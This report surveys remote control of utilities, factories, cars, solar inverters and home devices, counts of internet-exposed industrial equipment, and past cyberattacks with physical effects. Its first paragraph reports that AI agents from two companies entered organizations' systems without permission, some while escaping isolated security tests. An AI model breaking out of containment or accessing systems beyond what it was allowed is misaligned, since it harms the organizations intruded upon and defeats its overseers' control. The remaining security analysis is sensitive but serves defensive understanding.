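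Intrusions, including deliberate attacks on equipment, are better evidence of what outsiders can reach. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered real organizations' systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Several of these intrusions happened during security tests that the companies had meant to isolate from outside systems.

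## Remote control of factories, utilities and buildings

Most electricity substations and water pumping stations have no staff on site. Operators watch them from a control room that may be hundreds of miles away, and a crew drives out when something breaks or needs maintenance. Factories and large buildings usually have people in them, but suppliers and maintenance firms often log in to the equipment remotely.

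### One control room, many sites

Keeping someone at a site around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40 of them, minus vacation and sick leave. A utility with 40 pumping stations would need about 200 people to staff them all. If one person can monitor all 40 remotely, the utility needs only about five people for monitoring and can spend part of the savings on crews who visit the stations that need them.

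Of the equipment in the Purdue model, only the sensors, pumps and PLCs (levels 0 and 1) have to be at each station. The SCADA server and the operators' screens (level 2) can be anywhere with a link to the PLCs, and so can the systems for scheduling and records (level 3). Above these are the utility's office computers, which handle email and billing. A careful utility puts a firewall between the office and the control systems, so that an accountant can download last month's pumping figures but can't start a pump. Rodda and Mavroudis call this a "walled garden" and warn that the wall is a single point of failure, because the equipment behind it often has no defenses of its own.

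The link to each station depends on the terrain and the budget. Electricity companies often run their own optical fiber along their transmission lines. Radio avoids the cost of laying cable, but a hill in the way may require a relay mast. A cellular modem needs only phone coverage and a subscription, so it suits a lone well or pump house. Any link can fail, so engineers normally leave fast control to the PLC, which would keep filling the town's tank if it lost contact with the control room.

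### What operators can do remotely

John Boisvert, who runs Pennichuck Water in Nashua, says technicians can remotely turn a valve to adjust pressure across the network, or change the dose of disinfectant (New Hampshire Bulletin, *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers*). The table gives typical examples from other kinds of site.

| Site | From a control room | By people on site |
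|---|---|---|
| Water network | Start pumps, turn motorized valves, change chemical doses | Mend burst mains, take deliveries of chemicals, replace pumps |
| Electricity network | Open and close circuit breakers, adjust voltage | Repair fallen lines, cut back trees, ground equipment before working on it |
| Gas pipeline | Start compressors, change pressure, close motorized valves | Repair leaks, dig up and inspect pipe |
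| Wind farm | Stop, restart or limit turbines | Replace blades and gearboxes |
| Factory line | Change settings, diagnose faults | Clear jams, change tools, load unusual parts |
| Office building | Change heating, ventilation and lighting | Replace filters, free people from elevators |

Remote operators can control only equipment fitted with a motor or a switch, and many utility valves turn only by hand. Even so, operators can often limit the effects of a fault before a crew arrives. Suppose a tree brings down part of a power line that serves 2,000 homes, and remote switches divide the line into four sections of 500 homes each. The control room can disconnect the damaged section and feed the other three from neighboring lines, which restores power to about 1,500 homes within minutes while the other 500 wait for the crew.

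Jackson Keane, superintendent of the water treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, told the New Hampshire Bulletin that remote and automated operation lets the plant run with less than half the staff it would need offline. This is one manager's estimate, and it doesn't separate remote control from automation. A PLC that adjusts a chemical dose on its own needs no internet connection, so a plant could go offline and keep some of its automation.

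The estimate also suggests that the plant would need more than twice its usual staff at short notice if it lost these systems and had to run manually. Some American utilities lost such systems in July 2026, when attackers locked them out of exposed PLCs. Keane said that water systems might eventually have to disconnect from the internet completely to be safe, but that the cost would be huge.

Joshua Corman, who runs a nonprofit that helps utilities prepare for attacks, recommends limits that no remote command can override. One is a mechanical valve that prevents sudden changes in pressure. Another is a time-delay device, controlled only at the site, that stops anyone from switching a pump on and off so quickly that it burns out. Such devices reduce what software, including the utility's own, can do to the equipment.

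Few factories could run from a control room alone, because people still load parts, change tools and clear jams. One exception is FANUC, a Japanese robot maker that has reportedly run some of its own production unattended for weeks at a time.

### Suppliers and cloud servers

Outside companies often have remote access to a utility's systems, along with the utility's own operators. A machine's maker may log in to diagnose a fault, and an integrator, the firm that designs and installs a control system, may keep a connection to make changes later. Rodda and Mavroudis cite a survey by the security company Fortinet in which 54 percent of businesses had remote access to their operational technology (OT) in 2024, up from 40 percent in 2022. Fortinet sells products that protect such access, and the businesses it surveyed may not resemble a small town's water department.

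Owners don't always know about these connections. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), a report preview from the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a July CISA warning that operators, vendors and integrators install cellular modems that may be missing from a utility's records and routine checks. One integrator's habits can also affect many customers. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a study for the security company Bitsight, notes that if an integrator sets up PLCs identically at twenty sites, a weakness at one exists at all of them.

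Some operators have moved level 2 into the cloud. *ICS-Sniper* (Mitra, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that industrial operators increasingly host their SCADA services there to make large-scale automation cheaper. The cloud provider runs the servers, and messages to and from the site cross the internet, usually through an encrypted virtual private network (VPN). According to The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks*, Mitra and colleagues delayed the pumping of clean water in a laboratory model of a water plant by about 15 minutes by dropping selected encrypted messages at a router between the model and its cloud service. They have not shown this at a working plant.

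Umbelino adds that some newer PLCs can send data straight to a cloud platform. A PLC that does this skips the supervisory levels between the equipment and the outside world, so a firewall around the control room may not protect it.

### How scanners find exposed equipment

Private links are invisible from outside, so nobody can survey all connected equipment directly. Several organizations instead count the equipment exposed to the public internet. IPv4, the older and still most common kind of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for one organization to contact them all. At each address, a scanner tries numbered ports, the entry points for different services, and sends a short request in an industrial protocol, a standard message format for control equipment. If it gets a valid reply, it records a host, meaning whatever answered at that address.

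The reply matters because many other programs use the same port numbers. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) searched Censys's data by port number alone and got about 23 times as many hosts as when they required a proper exchange in an industrial protocol. The extra hosts were mostly running unrelated services.

A device that replies to an internet scan lets outsiders read something, if only its name or model. The reply doesn't prove that the device would obey a stranger's command, although Mladenov and colleagues note that many industrial protocols have no way to check who is sending a command. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans for 19 industrial protocols every day, doesn't test devices for specific weaknesses. Its *Accessible ICS Report* says such equipment is extremely unlikely to need to answer queries from the internet.

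Scanners also miss hosts. Durumeric, a founder of Censys, and colleagues (2025) estimate that the company detects 98 percent of services on the ten most popular ports but only 62 percent across all ports. Some network providers ask to be left out of scans, and the study from Delft and Norway had too little data to cover IPv6, the newer type of internet address.

### Why the totals differ

In *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, Kopriva (2024) compared three scanners in the same month. The table shows his figures alongside later ones.

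| Source | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver, from Kopriva | April 2024 | Devices on its industrial protocols | 61,700 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis, using the search engine Shodan | 2025 | Devices on 15 protocols | 68,243 |
| Censys, from Kopriva | April 2024 | Hosts on a few common protocols | 106,200 |
| Shodan, from Kopriva | April 2024 | Everything Shodan labels industrial | 111,100 |
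| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts running industrial services and tools | about 134,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses a month on 13 protocols | about 170,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses a month on 15 protocols | about 180,000 |
| Censys, from Kopriva | April 2024 | Everything Censys labeled industrial | 237,200 |

Much of the difference between the totals comes from what each source includes. Kopriva thought Censys's highest total was significantly inflated because its label covered devices that don't use any common industrial protocol. Among the other totals, one protocol, Modbus, accounts for most of the gap between Censys, which found 54,770 devices using it, and Shadowserver, which found about 6,300. Without Modbus, the two totals would be roughly 51,000 and 55,000.

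The lists of protocols differ too. Rodda and Mavroudis included a protocol for ships' navigation instruments, while Umbelino included one for managing backup power supplies. Rodda and Mavroudis also wrote their own searches instead of using Shodan's industrial label. They acknowledge that these searches don't reliably count devices that use unusual ports or don't identify themselves. This probably explains why their total is far below Shodan's.

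Bitsight's totals are high partly because they count some devices more than once. Many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time, and Umbelino counts every address that answers during a month. If 100,000 devices are exposed and 2,000 of them get a new address every day, daily scans over 30 days would find 158,000 addresses, with 98,000 from the stable devices and 60,000 from the other 2,000.

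Those numbers are invented, but addresses do change a lot. Mladenov and colleagues found that only 68 percent of the apparently real devices they saw in January 2024 were at the same addresses that April. The number of devices on each network had barely changed, so they concluded that most of the missing devices had moved to new addresses. Umbelino chose monthly totals because yearly ones would exaggerate the number of devices even more.

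Censys has also switched from reporting services to reporting hosts. In November 2024 it announced more than 145,000 exposed industrial control system services (Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024)), but it now reports about 129,000 hosts for that year. One host can run several services, which may account for much of the difference.

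The companies have a commercial interest in these counts. A large total makes the problem look urgent to customers, and claiming to be more accurate helps a company compete. Censys, which sells a product for finding exposed industrial equipment, has said that rivals such as Shodan often report larger totals because much of their data is outdated or duplicated. The academic studies mostly rely on the companies' data, so they aren't fully independent of these interests.

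### Is exposure increasing?

Exposure rose between 2021 and 2024 but has changed little since. Kopriva found that Shodan's and Censys's totals each grew by about 30,000 between May 2021 and April 2024, though Shodan's stayed around 100,000 for most of that time. Bitsight's monthly count peaked in January 2025 and then stayed around 170,000 on the 13 protocols that Bitsight had also tracked the year before. Umbelino had expected the count to pass 200,000 in 2025.

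Censys's count of industrial devices grew by about 4 percent between 2024 and early 2026, but classification errors could account for a change that small. Its first figure for early 2026, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, was 138,000, which implied growth of 7 percent. By August 27, Censys had removed hosts that were probably not real industrial devices, which left 134,000 (Censys 2026).

Regional shares have shifted more than the total. Europe's share of the hosts Censys counted fell from 36.5 to 32 percent over the same period, and France, Italy and Belgium accounted for about 85 percent of the decline. Asia's share rose from 22 to 25 percent. The United States has more than 40,000 hosts, over four times as many as Turkey, which ranks second.

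Counts based on industrial protocols may also miss part of the trend, because many newer controllers offer ordinary web pages and file-transfer services. Umbelino found that exposure through these services was slowly increasing.

### Decoys in the counts

Some apparent devices are decoys, known as honeypots. Security researchers and companies run software that imitates a PLC or a fuel gauge and record what attackers do to it. Mladenov and colleagues tried to separate honeypots from real equipment in Censys's data. They suspected that 15 percent of hosts were honeypots in April 2024 and 25 percent in January 2025.

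The researchers sorted suspected decoys by strength of evidence. The strongest evidence was a known flaw in a decoy program's imitation of real equipment, such as a serial number that appears only in the program's default settings. They also suspected any host in a data center, where they thought industrial equipment would be highly unusual, and any host with more than 30 open ports, because PLCs normally offer only a few services. Other signs, such as a university network, were weaker evidence. Leaving out the least certain cases lowers the estimated shares of decoys to about 10 and 21 percent.

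The method correctly flagged two decoys that the researchers had set up. A research network in the Netherlands confirmed that four suspected decoys on its network were there on purpose. One of the largest energy providers in Northern Europe confirmed that a device the method had classed as real was real, and that the company had exposed it by accident. But the method would class a decoy as real if it had one open port and was on an ordinary company's network.

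The data center rule probably also misclassifies some real systems as decoys. About three-quarters of the more certain decoys were at hosting providers, but any SCADA service that an operator has moved to the cloud is also at one. Emily Austin of Censys told SecurityWeek that the study may have found more decoys than Censys does because it used network type, though she called the overall approach reasonable (SecurityWeek's *Up to 25% of Internet-Exposed ICS Are Honeypots*).

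Between April 2024 and January 2025, the number of hosts in the study rose from 139,876 to 156,630, but the number left after removing suspected decoys fell slightly, from 119,534 to 116,764. The paper says that the number of real devices increased continuously, yet its tables show it rising and falling between about 108,000 and 120,000 over the year.

Nearly all the additional decoys used one protocol for debugging devices that run the VxWorks operating system. Among hosts that didn't use this protocol, decoys made up about 11 percent on both dates, according to the paper's figures. The counts by Umbelino and by Rodda and Mavroudis leave out this protocol, so decoys probably make up closer to 11 percent of those counts than 25 percent. Umbelino also removes known decoys before counting.

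*Identifying systemic cyber-security weaknesses in Internet-facing OT and consumer IoT networks* (Yaben Lopezosa, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, gives an estimate in the same range, that about a fifth of the results in published surveys of exposed OT are noise.

### Whose equipment it is

About 70 percent of the hosts Censys counts are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has been stable for two and a half years. Censys explains that pump houses, substations and remote wells often have no better connection than cellular. The registration record for a modem's IP address usually names the phone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed PLC may have no way to tell whether it runs a town's water supply or a car wash.

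This makes exposures hard to fix. Mladenov and colleagues told a Dutch internet provider about 246 exposed control systems on its network, and it replied that its security team would consider informing the customers. They also identified four industrial plants in Germany and wrote to them. After 90 days none had answered, and the controllers were still online.

Many exposed hosts are in buildings, not industrial plants. The 2022 draft of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* includes building automation in OT, so scanners count a system that heats an office alongside one that controls a substation. In the US, Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* found more than 40,000 exposed devices in 2024. Over half used building-control protocols, and excluding those reduced the total to 18,000. Worldwide, Niagara Fox and BACnet, two protocols common in buildings,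 accounted for about 27 percent of the apparently real devices that Mladenov and colleagues found in April 2024.

Building controls are probably exposed to the internet so often because contractors install and look after them. An office block rarely employs a control engineer, and a contractor who looks after heating in fifty buildings wants to adjust it without driving to each one. A quick way to do this is to put each system on the building's ordinary internet connection. A stranger who reached one of these systems might be able to turn off the heating, which would be a nuisance in an office but could be dangerous in a hospital or nursing home.

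### Connected but not exposed

Equipment exposed to the public internet is only a small part of what software can reach. Software can also control a substation on the electricity company's own fiber or a pump behind a properly configured VPN, but outsiders can't connect to them directly. Many mobile providers also have many customers share one public address, which usually stops outsiders from starting a connection to any of them. Mladenov and colleagues think address sharing explains why they found only 4,402 devices in China, fewer than in Spain or South Korea, which have much smaller economies. A country with a low count may therefore still have a lot of equipment online.

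In Fortinet's survey, the share of firms with remote access rose by 14 percentage points in two years, while most counts of exposed equipment barely changed. These counts can also miss equipment, since one exposed operator's screen may control dozens of pumps that are not exposed themselves.

### The missing total

Nobody knows how many controllers exist, so even a perfect count of exposed devices wouldn't show what share of controllers is exposed. Umbelino writes that such totals are rarely available even for a single country, and that a medium or large organization never quite finishes listing its own systems. Control hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, so recent sales figures wouldn't give the total either. If the world had 10 million controllers, 134,000 exposed hosts would be about 1.3 percent of them, and if it had 50 million, about 0.3 percent.

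Umbelino divides each country's exposures by the energy its industry uses, a rough stand-in for the number of industrial sites. Portugal has about 1,100 exposures and its industry uses 86 terawatt-hours, or 12.8 exposures per terawatt-hour. The UK has about 2,600 exposures and its industry uses 814 terawatt-hours, or 3.2 per terawatt-hour. Portugal therefore looks four times as exposed relative to its industry, despite having fewer exposures. Lithuania has by far the highest rate of any country, and the US is near the bottom.

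Umbelino acknowledges that this measure is coarse. A steelworks uses a lot of energy at a single site, so a country with heavy industry looks safer than it is, while one with many small workshops looks worse. Building controls also distort the measure, because they add to the exposures while the energy that offices use doesn't count as industrial.

The British energy figure also looks high. Industry's final energy use is roughly 250 terawatt-hours a year, according to government statistics. Using that number would raise the UK's rate to about 10, close to Portugal's, unless the Portuguese figure is too high for the same reason.

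## Cars, home devices and small energy equipment under cloud control

The maker of a home thermostat can command every connected thermostat it has sold, perhaps millions of them, although they belong to its customers. Cars, solar equipment and door locks increasingly work the same way. By contrast, a water utility's control room might command 40 pumping stations that the utility owns.

### From one app to a whole fleet

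Suppose someone leaving work wants to come home to a warm house. She raises the temperature in the thermostat maker's app, which sends her request to the maker's server. The server automatically looks up the thermostat linked to her account and sends it the new setting, and the thermostat turns on the boiler.

A cloud server can control a thermostat that isn't exposed to the internet. Home routers normally block connections that start outside, so the thermostat connects to the server and keeps the connection open to receive commands. A car does the same through a built-in cellular modem. Scans for exposed equipment therefore miss almost all of these devices.

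Accounts on the server differ in how many devices they can control. The homeowner's account controls one thermostat, an installer's may control several hundred, and an administrator's at the manufacturer may control all of them. A thief could make one house cold with the homeowner's password, or every customer's house at once with the administrator's.

The same connection carries software updates. The device should check the maker's digital signature before installing one, and careful makers send each update to a small part of the fleet first, so that a fault shows up in a few hundred homes rather than a million. A command can only do what the device's program allows, such as set a temperature between 5 and 30 degrees, while an update can replace the program and its limits, except those built into the hardware.

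The table shows typical functions, though models differ.

| Device | Remote commands | What an update can change | What usually works offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Lock, unlock, heat, locate | Braking, battery management, driver assistance | Driving |
| Solar inverter | Stop, start, limit output | Safety settings, response to the grid | Generating power |
| Home battery | Charge, discharge | Charging limits | Following the last schedule |
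| Car charger | Start, stop, slow down | Timing and power limits | Charging a car when someone plugs it in |
| Thermostat | Change the temperature | Schedules and control rules | The buttons on the wall |
| Door lock | Lock, unlock | Handling of entry codes | A key or keypad, if the lock has one |
| Smart meter | Read, disconnect the supply | Tariffs, security settings | The electricity supply |

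Smart meters are a partial exception to the pattern, because they normally answer to the utility and not to their maker.

### Cars

Most car apps can lock the doors, run the heating, start or stop charging, and show where the car is. Some can also start the engine of a parked car. Makers normally keep steering and braking out of these apps, but at least one service, General Motors' OnStar, can slow a moving car. When police ask, OnStar staff can reduce a stolen car's engine power.

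Software updates can affect a car's braking and power. In 2018 Consumer Reports criticized the Tesla Model 3's brakes after measuring a stopping distance of 152 feet from 60 miles per hour. Tesla sent out an update, and the magazine then measured 133 feet. In October 2025 a faulty update caused some Jeep Wrangler hybrids to lose power while being driven, and Jeep sent a correction.

The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2021 that about half of new cars sold worldwide were connected, and expected the share to reach about 95 percent by 2030. The share of all cars on the road is lower, because people keep cars for many years. A car can also have a modem without accepting remote commands. For example, the EU has required modems in new car models since 2018 so that the cars can call the emergency services after a crash, but the rule doesn't require remote control.

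In July 2015 two security researchers showed that they could control a Jeep's systems remotely, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recorded no crashes or injuries from the flaw (*ODI Resume*, 2015). The day before the recall, the cellular provider had closed the network port that made long-range access possible, and Fiat Chrysler said this protected all the vehicles immediately. Repairing the vehicles' software took much longer because owners had to install the update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), 38 percent of the vehicles had the repair by October 2015 and 80 percent by July 2016.

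Researchers have more recently found flaws in the makers' servers. In June 2024 a team led by the researcher Sam Curry found flaws in Kia's web systems that let anyone with a car's license plate number track the car, unlock it and start its engine, according to SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers*. The flaws affected every Kia with the necessary hardware, even if the owner had no active subscription to Kia's connected service, according to Curry's *Hacking Kia*. Kia fixed the problem in about two months, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*, and there were no known cases of misuse.

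That November, Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service, and they made it public in January 2025. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, the flaw gave access to all customer accounts and vehicles in the US, Canada and Japan. An attacker could have locked, unlocked, started or stopped any of the cars, and seen where each had been over the past year to within five meters. Subaru fixed it within a day. The flaws were on the companies' servers, so neither had to repair any cars.

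### The Norwegian bus tests

A vehicle's owner can also worry about the maker's ordinary access, even if nobody finds a flaw. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, to keep out external signals. Fortune (2025) reports that Yutong had access to its bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics, and that Ruter thought this access could "in theory" affect the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates remotely. Norway has around 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz.

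Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control (see Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). This contradicts Ruter's finding about access to control systems. Ruter's account seems the better evidence of what is technically possible, because Ruter examined a bus, while Yutong's reply mostly describes how it uses its access. Nobody has reported that Yutong interfered with a bus.

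Ruter kept the buses in service. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), the Yutong bus has only one access point to its critical functions, which makes it easy to isolate, and Ruter was setting up a way to hold back updates until it had reviewed them. Bus-News reports that weaknesses the testers found in the update platform had already been corrected. The VDL bus is harder to interfere with remotely, but someone has to install its security fixes in person.

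### Robotaxis

Unlike other connected cars, a robotaxi doesn't need a driver, so a request from an app is enough to move it across a city. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. Its cars also receive fixes far faster than the Jeeps did. When Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses, it had already sent them the corrected software.

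People still clean the cars, plug them in and fetch the ones that get stuck. Remote staff also advise a car that can't interpret what is ahead, although Waymo says the car drives itself. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for advice that a backlog formed. Some cars stopped in the street, and Waymo suspended the service. An open door can also strand a robotaxi, and Waymo has paid DoorDash couriers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers left open.

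### Who can command a solar roof

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it into the alternating current the grid uses. The inverter also controls how much power the panels export and disconnects them if the grid becomes unstable, so anyone who can send it commands can control the whole installation.

SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), written for the industry association by the consultancy DNV, is the most detailed public account of who can control solar inverters remotely. At large solar parks, the operator controls the inverters, and the maker usually has no direct access once the park is running. With rooftop systems, the maker, the installer and often the provider of a smart-home app can all send commands through the maker's cloud. About 65 percent of Europe's solar capacity was on roofs in 2024. DNV assumed that 70 percent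 of small systems were online but thought the true share was above 90 percent, partly because makers limit the warranty on inverters that aren't connected.

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, accounted for 55 percent of worldwide solar inverter shipments in 2024, according to PV Tech's *APAC led 589GW global PV inverters shipments in 2024* (2025). No other company had more than 5 percent, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie. The two companies' share of the Swiss market has passed 60 percent, according to Swissinfo's *Cyber flaws in solar systems pose risks to Swiss power grid*. Huawei told Swiss television that its customers operate the systems and can choose to run them offline, but security experts say running them offline is often impractical.

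Huawei shipped 114 gigawatts (GW) of inverters to Europe from 2015 to 2023, Sungrow 54 and the German company SMA 30, according to SolarPower Europe. If 70 percent of Huawei's are online, its servers could reach about 80 GW. DNV's analysts counted seven makers that could each reach more than 10 GW, though their shipment figures give only six. All these numbers probably overstate the capacity that makers could command directly, because they include solar parks and assume that customers installed every inverter shipped. But makers also supply updates to the parks.

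### Inverters that stopped

In November 2024 some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the US and displayed a message telling the owner to contact the dealer. Swissinfo describes this as a maker remotely disabling large numbers of inverters during a commercial dispute. Deye denied this, telling heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not controlled the inverters remotely and that only a few were affected, all of them in the US. It said a built-in check had found that the inverters were not authorized for sale there, and the message then appeared automatically.

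Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-made inverters under its own name, said the affected units were Deye-branded ones that other sellers had imported without authorization. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German blog BornCity, reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the check must have relied on Deye's servers. The cause is disputed, but even by Deye's account, the inverters stopped because of a rule Deye had written.

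Outsiders can also break into a manufacturer's cloud service. In August 2026 the German security company Jakkaru found a flaw in the cloud service that manages Sungrow's inverters. Sungrow fixed it on August 25, three days after receiving the report, according to pv magazine's *Sungrow patches iSolarCloud vulnerability after security researchers gain access* (2026). Jakkaru's head said he had gained access rights that would have let him control about 470,000 European installations. Sungrow disputes this and says another password protected the inverters' sensitive settings, according to Clubic's *Sans mot de passe ni alerte*. Sungrow found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

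By comparison, *Thousands of European solar park systems exposed online, say researchers* (2026) reports that the Dutch company Modat and the Netherlands' cybersecurity agency found 8,547 exposed systems at European solar parks. Each system may control a large park, so the two counts don't show which group produces more power. But an intruder would have to enter the exposed systems one by one, whereas Jakkaru described a single account that covered all 470,000 installations.

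Some inverters may have connections that their owners don't know about. In May 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that US experts had found undocumented communication devices inside Chinese inverters, which could bypass an owner's firewall. The Reuters report, republished by TechCentral, doesn't include the number of inverters examined or the names of their makers, and the US government had not publicly acknowledged the finding at the time. DNV's testers have found no direct evidence of a deliberate backdoor. But they note that industrial equipment often includes an extra cellular link for support, and that makers may document it poorly.

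### How many inverters would it take?

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second. If a power plant in Europe fails, the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 hertz, and plants held in reserve automatically raise their output. Continental Europe keeps enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW, roughly the output of two of its largest nuclear reactors.

An inverter for a large house might be rated at 10 kW, so 300,000 of them at full output would produce 3 GW. At half output it would take 600,000, and at night solar inverters produce nothing. Full output everywhere at once is unrealistic, since roofs face different directions and clouds cover some of them. But many installations are larger. F-NEWS's *Blackout*, citing the newspaper Die Zeit, reports that about 250,000 installations in Germany use Sungrow equipment, with a combined peak of 7.8 GW.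 That is an average of 31 kW, so about 96,000 average installations at full output would produce 3 GW.

Losing 3 GW wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout, because the grid is built to survive a loss of that size. In 2023 two French nuclear units disconnected at the same moment, removing 2.66 GW. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, according to SolarPower Europe, while automatic cuts to customers begin at 49 hertz. DNV estimated that a sudden loss of more than 10 GW would most likely set off a cascade, in which each failure causes others. Losing 10 GW would take a million 10-kilowatt inverters running at full output. DNV called for more research on this threshold, and outsiders can't check the detailed results of its simulations because they are confidential.

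Inverters also affect local voltage, and DNV's analysts warned that sudden voltage changes could cause other equipment to disconnect. Spain and Portugal had a blackout of this general kind in April 2025, when rising voltage caused one generator after another to disconnect. Investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack.

Batteries can add to the effect, and they also work at night. A 5-kilowatt home battery that switches from charging to discharging changes the balance by 10 kilowatts, as much as turning off one of the inverters in the example.

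### Virtual power plants

Electricity companies can use the same kind of control to help the grid. A virtual power plant is a group of small devices that software operates together as if they were one power station. When demand is high, the company's program sends a request for a certain amount of power, and other software divides the request among thousands of homes and passes it to the device makers' cloud services. Batteries discharge, car chargers pause and thermostats shift by a few degrees. Owners agree once, in return for payment, and can usually opt out on the day.

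On July 29, 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of 535 megawatts for two hours, or about 5 kilowatts each. Wood Mackenzie put the capacity of virtual power plants in North America at 37.5 gigawatts that year. That total includes businesses that agree to cut their own consumption, some of them by hand, so not all of it is under direct software control.

Customers who agree to let a company control their devices don't always expect how it will use that control. During a heat wave in August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado households in an energy emergency, so they couldn't lower the temperature. The households had joined a program that gave them a bill credit for letting Xcel adjust their thermostats, and they could normally override the changes.

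Sending the same command to many devices at once can disturb the grid. If a million 7-kilowatt chargers started together when a cheap night rate began, demand would jump by 7 gigawatts. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to stagger their switching by a random delay, up to ten minutes by default. This protects well against coincidence and ordinary mistakes, but less well against a malicious update, which could remove the delay.

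### Attacks through household appliances

The 2018 paper *BlackIoT*, by Princeton researchers Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor, examined whether hackers could cause a blackout without accessing any power company's systems, by taking over many air conditioners and water heaters and turning them on together. In a model of Poland's grid in the summer of 2008, a sudden 1 percent rise in demand caused a cascade of line failures that cut off 86 percent of the load. The paper estimated that an attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners to cause that rise, or one in each of 1.5 percent of Polish homes.

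Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied to the Princeton study in 2019 with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated attacks on a detailed model of a large North American grid, including the protections that real grids have, such as automatically cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. The simulated attacks could split the grid or force controlled outages, but a system-wide blackout was much harder to cause than the Princeton study had suggested.

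The two studies disagree mainly about the grid, not the appliances. A modelled grid that is already close to its limits and has few protections will collapse after a small disturbance. The 2019 results seem a better guide to a well-run grid, though a controlled outage still leaves some people without power. Both studies had hackers taking over appliances one at a time. An intruder in a large maker's cloud could skip that step, so getting enough devices would be less of an obstacle than either study assumed.

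### Homes that depend on a server

A utility can read a household's electricity consumption remotely through a smart meter. Many models also contain a switch that can cut off the supply, so the utility no longer has to send someone to cut off a customer who hasn't paid or to reconnect the power for a new tenant. US utilities had installed about 119 million smart meters by 2022, 72 percent of all their electricity meters, according to the Energy Information Administration.

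Because one system can send this command to millions of homes, its designers have added limits. In Britain the commands pass through a national network company, which can block them if a supplier sends an unusual number of them. Restoring gas also typically requires someone at home to press buttons on the meter, which gives them a chance to check that nobody left a stove on.

Door locks and thermostats rarely have such safeguards, and an ordinary mistake by the maker can disable them. In 2017 the company LockState sent the wrong update to about 500 smart locks, some of which belonged to Airbnb hosts. The locks could no longer connect to receive a correction, so owners had to mail back a part or wait for a replacement. Around the start of 2016 a faulty update drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left their owners without heating in winter.

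A device can also fail when its maker's cloud service goes down. During Amazon's outage in October 2025, some Eight Sleep heated and cooled mattress covers got stuck at the wrong temperature or in a raised position. The company soon added direct phone control over Bluetooth. Most thermostats and car chargers already have some local control, which costs little to include if the maker plans for it.

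Makers can also switch off a service for good. Nest, which belongs to Google's parent company, shut down the servers for the Revolv home-control hub in May 2016, and the hubs stopped working. Insteon, another home-automation company, took its servers offline without warning in April 2022, and they stayed off until a group of customers bought the business and restarted them. When the electric-car maker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, a New York leasing company that was buying about 3,000 of its cars learned that Fisker couldn't move the cars' connections to another server.

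Closing a phone network has the same effect. When American carriers shut down their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost automatic crash calls and remote commands, though people could still drive them. Google ended app support for its oldest Nest thermostats in October 2025. Their owners can no longer adjust them remotely but can still set the temperature by hand.

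## Cyberattacks that had physical effects, and the access they needed

Attackers have used software to cause physical effects for more than 25 years. They have usually stopped equipment or kept its owners from controlling it for hours or days, but have rarely damaged it.

Public knowledge of the older cases comes mostly from investigators. The security company Symantec analyzed the code of Stuxnet, a program that damaged an Iranian nuclear plant. The American power industry's information-sharing center and the training company SANS examined the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. Dragos, an industrial security company, described the attack on heating in Lviv. The German, Norwegian and Polish authorities reported on the cases in their own countries. In the table, preparation time is the time from the attackers' first known activity to the physical effect.

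| Incident | Access | Preparation | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy sewage system, Australia, 2000 | Radio, from a car nearby | Short, but the attacker had worked for the installer | About 800,000 liters of sewage spilled | Police caught him and crews cleaned up |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran (Stuxnet), about 2009-10 | Someone carried the software in | Years | About 1,000 centrifuges lost, by outside estimate | Staff replaced them |
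| German steel mill, reported 2014 (one source) | Remote, through the office network | Unknown | Heavy damage to a blast furnace | Unknown |
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Remote, through the office network | Six months or more | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | Remote | Months | About a fifth of the city's demand cut off for just over an hour | Staff switched by hand |
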